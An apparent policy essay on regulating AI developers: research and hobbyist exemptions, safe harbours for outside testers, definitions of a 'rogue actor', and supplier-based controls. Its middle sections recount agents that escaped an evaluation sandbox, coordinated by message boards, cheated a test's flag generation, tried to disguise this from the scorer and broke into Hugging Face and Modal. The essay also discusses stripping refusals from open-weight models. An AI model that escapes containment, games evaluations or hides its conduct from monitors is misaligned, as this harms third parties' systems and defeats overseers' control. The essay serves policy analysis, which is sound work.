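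New York's RAISE Act, as amended by the State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires much the same short report but allows only 72 hours to file it, starting when the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred. A large company can have staff on call for this, but a two-person laboratory might spend all three days working out what happened.

Cedar's model is too small to be covered by either law, but a legislator could copy the short forms and apply them at a much lower threshold. The length of the documents, the number of updates and the share of the costs can all increase with the developer's size. A ban on misleading the public about a model's dangers places no burden on honest developers, so it can apply to everyone from the start.

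Testing is harder to scale down for a small developer, because its model may need the same specialists as a large one's. New York's act contains a possible way to pay for them, since it requires large frontier developers to cover the state's costs of administering the act, each paying a proportionate share. The act does not provide for a testing service, but a legislator could add one, funded the same way, so that Cedar could have its model tested free. If the service cost $10 million a year and ten large developers split that equally, each would pay $1 million, or less than 0.2% of its revenue.

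*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by Governor Newsom's expert group, suggests that states could use the expertise of federal AI institutions for standard risk evaluations. The federal testing centre's small budget, however, makes it a doubtful partner for now. The report also cites California's pesticide regulator, which fines violators but offers targeted support for safer pest control. The report argues that this support lets smaller businesses afford better practices. SB 53 also plans a public computing cluster, CalCompute, preferably within the University of California. The cluster could host tests for small developers, but this part of the law takes effect only if the state funds it.

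A free service could still delay small developers if it had a long queue. For a laboratory with six months of funding, a nine-month wait has the same effect as a ban. The law should therefore set a deadline for the evaluators as well as a duty for the developer, and let models that pass a quick automated screening skip the longer examination.

### Exemptions for universities

SB 53 has no exemption for academic institutions, as Morrison Foerster points out, but the amended RAISE Act does. The New York State Senate's *Section 1426* (2026) exempts "accredited colleges and universities in New York state" to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium established under state law, without requiring that its work be academic.

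The words "in New York state" were not in an earlier State Senate version of the bill, which exempted accredited universities anywhere. Now a university in Boston that trained a frontier model and released it in New York would have duties that a university in Buffalo would not. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* notes that the act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. That limit could help the act survive a challenge under the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that restricts states from burdening trade with other states. But an exemption that favours New York's own universities might invite such a challenge.

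The phrase "to the extent" presumably means that a university loses the exemption when it licenses a model to a bank. The act does not define academic research, so it's less clear whether the exemption still applies when a professor uploads a model's weights alongside a paper. If the upload counts as research, the university has no duties under the act. It would not even have to report a death caused by the model, although filling in four items on a form would barely interfere with research.

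The exemption also belongs to the university, not to the people doing the work. The amending bill defines a "person" to include individuals and any "group of persons acting in concert". If a professor and her students left the university and continued the same project as an independent group, they could therefore become frontier developers.

This matters little at 10^26 operations, since few universities can spend $140 million on a training run. It would matter much more if a legislator copied the exemption into a rule requiring people to test dangerous models before publishing the weights. Suppose Farah, who used to work in a university laboratory in New York, now studies models at home, while her former colleague Grace still works at the university. Both want to learn how to make a model's refusals harder to remove. They each use the same data to remove the refusals from Cedar's first model,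 as Dana did, for about $4 each.

If both upload the result, Farah has broken the rule unless she tested the model first. Grace may be exempt, even though her files are identical to Farah's.

One defence of this difference is that universities supervise their staff. They have named officers, insurance and ethics committees, and a regulator knows where to find them. But Section 1426 doesn't require any committee to examine the model, and many ethics committees mainly review research on people or animals. If supervision is the reason for the exemption, the legislator should make it a condition. Farah could then qualify too by asking a university, a nonprofit or the public testing service to review her plans.

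### Research and hobby work in the EU

The EU's exemptions depend on the kind of work, so they initially apply to Farah and Grace in the same way. Article 2(6) of the AI Act, as archived in the Emerging Technology Observatory's AGORA, excludes models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service. Both women can therefore remove a model's refusals and run their experiments without any duties under the Act.

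Recital 25 of the AI Act says the exclusions are meant to protect scientific freedom, but the Act applies once a system resulting from research goes on the market or into service. The recital also says researchers should follow recognised ethical and professional standards, but it doesn't name anyone to check that they do.

The word "sole" makes Article 2(6) narrow. If a hospital starts using a research model to schedule patients, research is no longer the model's only purpose. Anyone can use a publicly downloadable model for any purpose, so Farah would struggle to rely on Article 2(6) after publishing hers. A licence that allowed only research might strengthen her legal argument, but it would not stop a criminal from using the model.

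Her better argument is that she never placed the model on the market. According to the law firm Freshfields, a general-purpose model is placed on the EU market when someone first makes it available there in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they charge for it. The European Commission lists uploading a model to a public repository as one example. Cedar's free upload would probably count, since Cedar is a business, but Farah's might not.

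The European Commission's *Blue Guide*, a general handbook on EU product law, defines commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context. Whether an activity counts is decided case by case, based on factors such as how regularly someone supplies goods, what the goods are like and what the supplier intends. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not, in principle, count. However, Cooley's *The New Blue* (2022) notes that the *Blue Guide*'s 2022 edition dropped earlier guidance that sales between consumers are generally not commercial. The handbook was not written for AI, so nobody can be sure how a court would apply it to model weights.

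Farah would probably be a hobbyist if she uploaded one model free of charge. The Commission would have a much better case that she was not one if she published a new version every month and advertised her consulting services beside it. It might also argue that the hobbyist principle was not meant for dangerous models, since the product's characteristics are one of the factors.

The principle makes more sense for physical goods, because an occasional gift of a faulty product can cause much less harm than an occasional upload of a dangerous model. A hobbyist who gives away three badly wired lamps can start at most three fires, but one who uploads a single model may supply 100,000 people, each of whom can make more copies.

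A commerce test can thus leave Farah free to publish a dangerous model while a small firm has to document a harmless general-purpose model that it sells. The one-third rule for modified models would probably exempt Farah anyway. The gap is more serious for volunteers who train a model from scratch on donated chips. They can't claim that another developer is the provider, so their duties may depend entirely on whether their work is commercial.

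Governments have good reasons to treat businesses more strictly than hobbyists. Businesses profit from the risk and can pass compliance costs on to customers, whereas closely regulating unpaid tinkering requires monitoring what people do at home. These reasons justify exempting hobbyists from fees, audits and most paperwork, but not from testing a model before they publish it if it could help someone attack a hospital.

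### When biology's rules followed the money

Rules tied to government funding can miss privately funded work, as American policy on dangerous biological research shows. For years, the federal government required special review of certain experiments, such as those that might make a virus more contagious, mainly as a condition of federal funding. Laboratories that took no federal money had no such duty. Separate regulations restrict the possession of certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, whoever funds the work, but they do not cover every risky experiment.

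The policy had a practical advantage because an agency can attach conditions to its own grants without waiting for Congress, and can withhold money from a university that ignores them. But a privately funded company could do the same experiment without the review, even though an escaped virus would be just as dangerous.

On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, partly to close this gap. It gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy 180 days to develop a strategy to control and track dangerous research done without federal funding. If the government lacked the legal authority to do this, the office was to propose legislation. The order also called for a new policy on federally funded research within 120 days and suspended some funding in the meantime.

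The government could suspend funding quickly because it already controlled the grants. But it missed the September 2025 deadline for the new policy, and apparently also missed the November deadline for the strategy on privately funded work. An executive order can direct agencies to look for a solution, but only Congress can give them new powers over private laboratories.

A rule for AI would have the same gap if its duties came only with research grants, government contracts or time on a public computing cluster. Grace might need all three, but the rule would miss Farah, who needs only $4. To cover her, a legislature would have to attach a duty to what she does with the model. Funding conditions are still worth having because they can cover universities before a legislature acts.

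### Protecting people who test models in good faith

Independent researchers also find dangers in other people's models, and a rule for developers should not deter them. Bommasani and colleagues describe three advantages that outside evaluators have over a company's own staff or contractors. Thousands of people are willing to do this work, far more than any company employs. They come from more varied backgrounds and may notice harms that the developer's staff overlook. They are also independent of the developer.

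Evaluators can usually get access to a model, but they may not have permission to test it. Companies' terms of service often forbid tests that would reveal safety flaws, so a researcher who runs them risks losing her account or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for people who test models in the public interest. The California report supports the idea and compares it to protections for people who look for flaws in computer security.

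The legislature did not include such a safe harbour in SB 53. The law's whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for safety risks. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to the state, but the state only has to review reports from developers and "may review" the others. If Farah reported a serious incident involving Alder's model, officials could leave her report unread. New York has the same arrangement.

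A useful safe harbour would need to protect researchers from both lawsuits and bans. If Alder couldn't sue Farah but could permanently close her account, she still couldn't finish her study. She doesn't need an account to use Cedar's open-weight model, so the protection matters most for closed models. The protection should not depend on having a university post, because much of the value of outside testing comes from the number and variety of testers.

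Companies can reasonably object that a researcher trying to make a model explain how to attack a power station can look exactly like an attacker in their logs. Alder should therefore be free to suspend Farah's account at first, provided it restores the account promptly once she shows what she was doing. The law could help by letting her register a test with an independent body beforehand. If she had to ask Alder's permission instead, Alder could refuse the tests most likely to embarrass it.

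The protection also needs conditions. Farah should not touch other users' data, damage live systems or use what she finds for anything except research. She should notify the developer before publishing details that would help an attacker. Bommasani and colleagues point out that methods for getting past one model's safeguards often work on other companies' models. They recommend a system for passing warnings to everyone who may need to act, including businesses that build on the model.

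Notice is less useful for an open-weight model, because Cedar can't make anyone install a corrected version while Farah waits to publish. A fixed waiting period for every model would therefore delay some research without making the public much safer. For open-weight models, it would make more sense to let researchers publish a general warning early and the exact method later.

Legal protection for testing should not cover publishing a more dangerous model. Otherwise, anyone who removed a model's refusals could upload the result and call it research. Farah can prove that the refusals are easy to remove by describing her results and letting another evaluator repeat the experiment privately.

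### Judging an exemption

Seven questions help show whether an exemption suits its purpose. The table applies them to Farah, who wants to publish the stripped model with her paper. It assumes that New York's university exemption and the EU's limits on research and commerce were each part of a rule that would otherwise require her to test the model before publishing it.

| Question | University exemption | Research and commerce limits |
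|---|---|---|
| What earns the exemption? | Academic research by a university in the state | A purely scientific purpose, work before release, or non-commercial supply |
| Does that make the model less dangerous? | Only if someone at the university supervises the work | Keeping the weights private does, but supplying them free does not |
| Would Farah and Grace get the same answer? | No | Probably, if neither acts commercially |
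| Does the exemption end at publication? | Unclear | Not necessarily, because a hobbyist's upload may not count as market supply |
| Which duties does it remove? | All of them | All of them |
| Can an outsider check it? | The post, easily; the academic purpose, less so | Often only by investigating what she intended |
| Could someone with bad intentions claim it? | Only through a qualifying university | Yes, by giving the model away and claiming to be a hobbyist |

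A better exemption would cover Farah's private research but not publication. She could fine-tune the model, remove its refusals and test it without telling anybody. She would need to register only if she wanted protection while testing someone else's service.

She could also share the stripped model with a few people who needed it to check her results. Under SB 53, giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deploying it, so it does not trigger the short report. A legislator could adapt this exemption, but for a dangerous model it should also require the recipients to keep the weights private, because one careless upload would have the same effect as publication.

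Before publishing the weights, Farah would need to have the model tested, which the public service could do free. She would also fill in a short form naming the original model, describing her changes and giving a way to contact her. Because Cedar's model is dangerous without its refusals, the stripped model would fail the test, and she would have to keep its weights private. She could still publish the paper if she left out any instructions for removing the refusals. Grace would have to do the same.

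## Defining a rogue actor

If Farah published the stripped model despite the failed test, some officials would call her a "rogue actor," a vague phrase that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used in May. A statute against rogue actors would mean almost nothing without a definition.

A rogue actor is a person, group or state, while a rogue AI is a system that acts against its instructions or outside the limits its developer set. Commentators often confuse the two. A thief who uses an obedient model to write malicious software is a rogue actor, but the model is not a rogue AI. A careful company may also lose control of a model without being a rogue actor. The hardest cases involve both a model that broke its limits and people who could have stopped it, as happened at OpenAI in July 2026.

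### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could attack software. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent (a copy of a model that uses software tools to work through a task on its own) has to exploit a flaw in a program to recover a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. But the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a service for installing software packages, and Artifactory could reach the internet.

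On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file, and on 26 May an agent used the service to send a request to the open internet. By late June agents had administrator rights over Artifactory, and on 4 July their activity crashed it. OpenAI's security team opened an incident the next day, blocked a known route to higher privileges and later rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. The cybersecurity tests then resumed. Another team had noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders handling the July incident did not know a message board existed.

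By 8 July the agents had a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a review by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which counted about 1,200 agents using the board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours of the first message, agents had found a general way to cheat by working out how ExploitGym generates its flags. Some had also read the published paper about the test and wrongly inferred that OpenAI's automatic scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. Agents therefore spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and to disguise what they had done. This could not have raised their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never made that check.

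The agents' search spread to other companies' systems. On 9 July an agent took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. The next day an agent collected 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet. On 11 July agents used previously unknown flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and by 12 July they had administrator-level access to several clusters of machines. They obtained limited private data. About 700 agents joined the attack, and the most common purpose in their written reasoning was to find out how the scorer worked. Some agents did not take part, and one described the intrusion as "clearly unethical".

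Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July, a day after a security alert led it to investigate. By then agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that they no longer worked. For several days, therefore, Hugging Face could describe what the attacker had done but could not identify the attacker or say whether it held a licence, came from a hostile country or meant harm.

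No one at OpenAI ordered the attack, so it is a clear case of rogue AI. But a useful definition of a rogue actor has to depend on what the people in charge knew, decided and neglected. If losing control of a model were enough to make its developer a rogue actor, the label would fit much of the industry. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

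### Status

One way to define a rogue actor is by whether the person has backing, such as a licence, a company or a university. The best-known legal model is the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), which requires every state to prohibit non-State actors from making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It defines a non-State actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activities that the resolution covers. The United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* explains that this term is broader than "terrorist". It would also include a chemist who made nerve gas out of curiosity.

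The definition depends on authority for the particular activity, so a government chemist who made nerve gas at home would also lack that authority. This is a better test than employment, but it transfers badly to AI. Neither OpenAI nor Dana is an arm of the state, and neither needs a licence to train a model in the United States, so a literal copy of the definition would make both non-State actors. To separate them, a legislator would have to create a licence or rely on affiliation. An affiliation test would treat Farah as a rogue and Grace as respectable, although their files are identical.

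Resolution 1540 can define the people it targets by whether they act under a state's authority because private people have almost no good reason to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Making them is so clearly wrong that the law only has to exempt the few who do it with that authority. But training or modifying an AI model is usually harmless, so the lack of a licence or an employer is little evidence that a person is dangerous.

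The resolution might apply to some AI models directly. It also requires states to control "related materials", which include technology on national control lists that someone could use to design or produce the prohibited weapons. If a state put the weights of a model with dangerous biological abilities on such a list, the resolution would arguably require the state to control them. That would be a rule about a dangerous object, and it would apply to the state's largest company as well as to a hobbyist.

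### Official lists

A government can name rogue actors instead of describing them. American regulations include a list of foreign adversaries. In August 2026, the version in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, listed five countries (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia) and one individual, the Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro. The Secretary of Commerce can revise the list at his discretion, and revisions take effect on publication.

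A second list, in eCFR's *Determination of Countries of Concern*, governs foreign access to sensitive American data. It has the same five countries but names Venezuela itself instead of Maduro. The attorney general determined that the six governments had engaged in "a long-term pattern or serious instances of conduct" that seriously harmed American security, and that they might exploit the data. The governments' conduct justifies the listing, but once a country is listed, the listing applies regardless of what a particular company there does.

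The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) relies on an ordinary list of countries, although its full title refers to restrictions on the more alarming "Covered High-Risk Actors". That phrase appears nowhere else in the bill, which does not define it. The bill instead uses the term "country of concern", and would require a licence to export advanced AI chips to any entity that is located or has its headquarters in such a country, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters there. The House version lists the usual five countries and Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros", an entry that stops applying once he is out of power. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced on 30 April, drops Venezuela and lets the Secretary of State add countries from an existing export-control group. Both versions will lapse with the present Congress unless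 it passes them first.

An exporter can check a list of countries in minutes. This may be enough for chips, because the exporter needs a quick answer about where a shipment is going. As a definition of a rogue developer, however, such a list is both too broad and too narrow. It treats a cautious laboratory in Hangzhou the same as a reckless one nearby, and it misses someone in California with stolen model weights. A list of named people would also miss anyone who has not been identified.

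The State Department used to call a similar group of countries "rogue states", a harsher label. On 19 June 2000, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright announced that the United States now called them "states of concern". Her spokesman, Richard Boucher, said in the U.S. Department of State's *Daily Press Briefing* (2000) that the name had changed because the countries had begun to change in different ways and a single description no longer suited them all. He said the category had "outlived its usefulness", but that policy had not changed and the same countries were on the new list.

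O'Sullivan (2000), in *Replacing the Rogue Rhetoric*, argued that no objective criteria had ever defined the old label, although officials regularly applied it to Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea. It helped win domestic support for hard policies, but it implied that these countries were beyond rehabilitation, which made it hard for officials to offer them anything in return for better behaviour. She proposed applying the word to certain behaviours instead of regimes, so that a country could lose the label by changing what it did. Three of the five countries are on both of the American lists today, which suggests that governments rename such lists more readily than they remove countries from them.

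### Intent to harm

Many people would define a rogue actor as someone who intends harm. Texas's AI law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, uses this kind of test. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, a person may not develop or deploy an AI system "in a manner that intentionally aims" to incite or encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. The prohibition has no threshold for compute or revenue. According to Tech Policy Press, the law covers developers whose systems are sold, leased or given away in Texas, so it can apply to a hobbyist who uploads a system for free.

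Because the test requires intent, it doesn't apply to honest developers. But intent is hard to prove when the developer is anonymous. Small differences in wording also matter. Another prohibition in the Texas law applies only to systems made "with the sole intent" of impairing someone's constitutional rights. A developer who wanted both to impair those rights and to make money could argue that impairing them was not the sole intent.

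Some people would nevertheless meet any test of malice. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), an essay on technologies that could let small groups cause enormous destruction, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "apocalyptic residual" for the few actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so harmed them greatly. They might act from ideology, hatred or despair. Even a tiny number of them could matter if the means of destruction became easy to obtain.

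Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million belongs to this group. If 1,000 people chosen at random can use a dangerous model, the chance that at least one of them belongs to the group is about 0.1%. If a million can use it, the chance is about 63%. The chance rises only because more people have access, as the people in the group are no worse or more common than before.

This is a reason to take malice seriously, but it gives little support to a rule that works only by punishing malicious people. People who accept their own ruin will not fear prison, and prosecutors can usually prove their intent only after they have acted. Protection has to come earlier, from the choices of people who can still be persuaded or deterred, such as the developer who decides whether to publish a model's weights.

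### People who mean well

Those developers can cause a disaster even if they mean well. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem in a 2016 paper and called it the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people can each take the same step alone, all want the best for everyone, and each must estimate whether the step would do good. If even one is too optimistic, the step goes ahead, however many others correctly hold back.

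Imagine that N laboratories have each trained a similar model, and that publishing any one of them would do more harm than good. Every laboratory studies the question honestly, but each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding to publish. A single laboratory holds back with probability 0.95. If their errors are independent, all N hold back with probability 0.95^N, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is:

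1 − 0.95^N

The chance that at least one laboratory gets it wrong is 23% for 5 laboratories and 92% for 50. It rises because more laboratories could make the mistake, even though none has become more careless.

The formula depends heavily on the assumption that laboratories make their decisions independently. In practice, they read the same research, hire from the same universities and often use the same tests, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If their decisions matched perfectly, the chance of a wrongful release would stay at 5% regardless of the number of laboratories.

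A more realistic case lies between the two. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a test all the laboratories rely on is wrong and leads them all to publish. Otherwise, each laboratory has an independent chance of about 1% of publishing wrongly, so its overall chance of error is still 5%. The chance of at least one wrongful release is then 9% with 5 laboratories and 43% with 50. The curse is weaker than the simple formula suggests, but still serious.

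The formula also assumes that each laboratory's 5% chance of error is fixed. But a laboratory that sees 49 rivals preparing to publish may decide its own caution is pointless, so each laboratory's chance of error could rise with the size of the group.

A definition that requires malice would miss all 50 laboratories, including the one that published. Calling that laboratory a rogue because it guessed wrong would be unfair, since its staff may have been as careful as everyone else's. It would be better for the law to change how laboratories decide whether to release. If each laboratory needed approval from an outside evaluator who also had an independent 5% chance of error, a harmful release would require both to be wrong. For 50 laboratories, the chance of at least one such release would fall from 92% to about 12%. However, evaluators will sometimes block a release that would have done good.

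Such a rule lets the law distinguish a laboratory that followed the procedure and was unlucky from one that skipped it because it was sure of its own judgement. The second laboratory may have good motives, but by skipping the procedure it has decided for everyone on the basis of its own optimism alone.

### Broken rules, missing safeguards and harm

A breach test checks for this kind of violation. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the US Senate bill discussed earlier, is a strict version. Nobody could deploy an advanced AI system without taking part in the federal testing programme, and "deploy" expressly includes an open-source release. Violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The penalty clause does not mention intent or knowledge, so a company that concealed a model would face the same minimum fine as a professor who released one without having heard of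 the programme.

A breach is easier to prove than intent, and the rule can be published in advance. But a breach can be innocent or trivial, such as filing a form a week late. Evasion deserves harsher treatment because it almost always involves a plan. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the penalties in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would apply to attempts to circumvent its prohibitions as well as to violations. A clause like that could cover a company that split a training run between two subsidiaries to stay below a threshold. Neither test works where the rules are voluntary, because a company that declines to sign the White House Accord, for example, has no rule to break or evade.

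People often have good reasons to switch off safeguards, so missing safeguards are not strong evidence of danger. Farah needs a model without refusals for her research, and evaluators should test open-weight models that way. The useful legal idea here is recklessness. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for state criminal laws that the American Law Institute published in 1962, people are reckless if they consciously disregard a "substantial and unjustifiable risk" and so depart grossly from how a law-abiding person would behave. Someone who should have noticed the risk but did not is negligent, which is less serious.

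Recklessness depends on both the danger and the reason for accepting it. Farah's private experiment on a stripped model involves little risk to others and has a good purpose. If she uploaded the same model after reading its test result, she would be knowingly taking a large risk that her research did not require. However, the words "substantial" and "unjustifiable" leave much to a court's judgment, and the court may have few accepted standards to compare a developer with. A statute can help by naming minimum precautions, such as a test before publication, and treating a decision to skip them as evidence of recklessness.

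Harm is the simplest test to explain, but it comes too late. California's SB 53 uses it for stolen weights, so the state may not hear about a theft until someone is hurt. Harm also depends on luck, because two people can publish equally dangerous models and only one of those models may reach a murderer. Courts can reasonably consider harm when they set compensation or a sentence, but a definition based on harm alone would excuse anyone whose dangerous conduct had not yet hurt someone.

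### The tests on six cases

The table shows how the six tests apply to OpenAI's conduct in July and to five invented cases. The results assume a law under which developers above a compute threshold must file a notice, and anyone who publishes the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities must test the model first.

The anonymous modifier removed the refusals from such a model and uploaded it without testing it. The foreign laboratory, in China, tests its models carefully but sells access to Americans without filing the notice. The university team crossed the threshold unknowingly because it forgot to count the operations it used to generate training text. The thief, who works alone, copied a company's weights to sell them. The employee of an established developer switched off the company's monitoring software to start a training run that her manager had refused to approve.

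| Case | No licence, company or university | On an official list | Intent to harm | Breach or evasion | Safeguards absent | Harm caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2026 | No | No | No | Unclear | Yes, in part | Yes |
| Anonymous modifier | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Yes | None known |
| Foreign laboratory | No | Yes, through its country | No | Yes | No | No |
| University team | No | No | No | Yes, unknowingly | No | No |
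| Thief of weights | Yes | No | Not necessarily | Yes | Probably | Yes, to the owner |
| Employee | No | No | No | Yes, of company rules at least | Yes | No |

Definitions based on status or on a list work worst. A definition based on status would miss the employee, who has a respectable employer but no permission for what she did. A list would single out the foreign laboratory, which is among the least dangerous of the six. A definition based on intent might miss all six, since even the thief may only want money. A definition based on breach covers five of the six but treats the university's arithmetic mistake like a theft.

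A workable definition can combine the two tests that concern decisions. A rogue actor would be a person or organisation that knowingly breaks or evades a legal duty meant to prevent serious harm from an AI model, or consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of such harm. Anyone who broke a rule by accident would still have to correct the breach and might pay a fine, but would not count as a rogue actor.

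Under this definition, the thief is a rogue actor. So is the modifier, if a prosecutor can show that he knew about the duty to test or knew how dangerous the model was. The university team is not, unless it keeps quiet after discovering its error. Whether the foreign laboratory is a rogue actor depends on what the notice is for. If regulators need the notice to find dangerous models, deliberately refusing to file makes the laboratory a rogue actor, but missing a deadline does not. The laboratory could lose the label by filing, which is the kind of exit O'Sullivan wanted for states.

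The employee is probably a rogue actor, because she deliberately disabled a safeguard that the company had installed. If the run exceeded the threshold, she may also have broken the law. Employing her does not by itself make the company a rogue actor, but it might become one if its managers discovered the run and let it continue because the results looked promising.

OpenAI is the hardest case. Its agents entered other companies' systems without permission, but computer crime laws generally require that a person intended to do so. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The evidence on whether OpenAI was reckless is mixed.

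OpenAI deliberately ran the models with reduced safeguards. The company had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company later found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls could make an agent over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. It restarted the tests within days of an outage that its agents had caused. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several signs and failed to act on them.

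In OpenAI's favour, reducing the safeguards had a legitimate purpose, since the tests were meant to show what the models could do. The company had tested the sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. Its security team responded to the July outage, though OpenAI had not yet understood how the agents' messages and internet access affected its ability to contain them. Once OpenAI knew its agents were responsible, it notified Hugging Face, announced its involvement the next day and isolated the model's weights.

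These facts make a strong case for negligence but do not establish recklessness, which requires someone who understood the risk and went ahead. The team that noticed the forbidden internet access in May may not have had the power to stop the July tests, and the leaders who had that power apparently did not know all the facts. Legislators have to decide whether a company counts as knowing what its employees collectively know. If it does not, companies have a reason to keep bad news from the people in charge.

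Outsiders also have to rely mainly on OpenAI's description of its own precautions. METR and Redwood took no payment and had about 1,300 transcripts, but their agreement with the company covered only the agents' behaviour, not the effectiveness of the safeguards. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

### Who gets to use the label

Critics of the term object that powerful organisations will define it to suit themselves. An established developer benefits if the public thinks danger comes from others. In its account of the attack by its own agents, OpenAI warns that other models, "including open-source ones", will soon be as capable, and that others may use such models for deliberate attacks. The warning is reasonable, but it also shifts attention from the company that lost control of its agents to people who have not yet done anything.

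States have a similar interest. According to the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, the United States circulated its draft of Resolution 1540 for months among the five permanent members of the Security Council before the ten elected members could debate it. The treaty against nuclear proliferation recognises all five as nuclear-weapon states. The resolution expressly leaves rights under that treaty unchanged, and its definition of a non-State actor excludes anyone who acts with a state's lawful authority. A government that copied this approach for AI could forbid volunteers to do something while allowing its own intelligence service to do it.

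The best reply is to define a rogue actor by conduct, because the definition then also applies to the people who wrote it. Under the test proposed above, OpenAI's size and its signature on the Accord would not protect it if its managers had knowingly taken an unjustifiable risk. A laboratory in China would not meet the test just by being Chinese. An official who ordered the theft of a company's model weights would be treated the same as the thief unless the legislature wrote an exemption, which it would at least have to defend in public.

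A law worded the same for every developer can still be enforced unequally. Prosecutors choose their cases, and they may rather charge a defendant without lawyers than a company that works closely with the government. States rarely prosecute their own agencies. A legislator can limit this favouritism by publishing the criteria, letting a court review the decision and requiring officials to explain why they closed a case. To judge OpenAI's conduct, that court would need the company's internal messages from late May, so the law would also have to give an outside investigator the power to obtain them.

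## Reaching developers through their suppliers

A regulator cannot inspect, warn or fine a developer it does not know exists. But hardly anyone makes and distributes an advanced model without relying on other businesses. The developer has to buy or rent chips, and if it wants users, it has to put the model where they can get it. The businesses that supply chips and distribute models have addresses and customer records, so laws that impose duties on them can reach developers who would never have registered with a regulator.

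### The size of the job

Whether a supplier notices a training run depends mainly on the run's size. The table uses the rate given earlier for an H100 chip, 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, and a rental price of $2 an hour. It also assumes that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power.

| Job | Chip-hours | Chips to finish in 100 days | Power | Rental cost |
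|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | 69 million | 29,000 | 41 megawatts | $140 million |
| 10^25 operations | 6.9 million | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | $14 million |
| 10^24 operations | 690,000 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | $1.4 million |
| Dana's fine-tuning, 3 × 10^18 | 2 | One chip for two hours | Negligible | $4 |

No provider could overlook the largest run, because few have 29,000 chips to spare and the customer would have to negotiate for them well in advance. The run of 10^25 would still require a $14 million contract, so sales staff would know the customer, though they might not know whether the chips were training a model or answering the users of a popular app. A large provider has many customers who rent 290 chips, so it would have no particular reason to ask about the run of 10^24, and Dana's job would look no different to it from a student's homework.

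Fine-tuning takes so little computation because the model's original training has already produced most of the abilities it needs. Dana used one token for every three million in Cedar's training run. Even a larger job can be cheap. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the cost of fine-tuning as low as $200, enough for 100 chip-hours. A provider that examined every job of that size would have to examine nearly all its customers.

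### Chip sellers

A chip seller knows who bought its chips, how many they bought and where it sent them, but learns little about what happens to the chips afterward. For years, American export law restricted sales to China, relying on what sellers knew about each order. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips found they could apparently rent them in other countries, and that data centres multiplied in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.

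On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, put into force a rule against this practice. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre providing more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, to certain foreign companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100s.

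National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS now expects sellers to keep records of how a foreign data centre checks who owns the companies it serves. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, the seller must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead with the sale. Sales to five countries with a high risk of diversion need a licence, unless the recipient is an American-based company or its subsidiary. For these exempt sales, the seller files a monthly report listing the parties, their ultimate parents, the product and the quantity.

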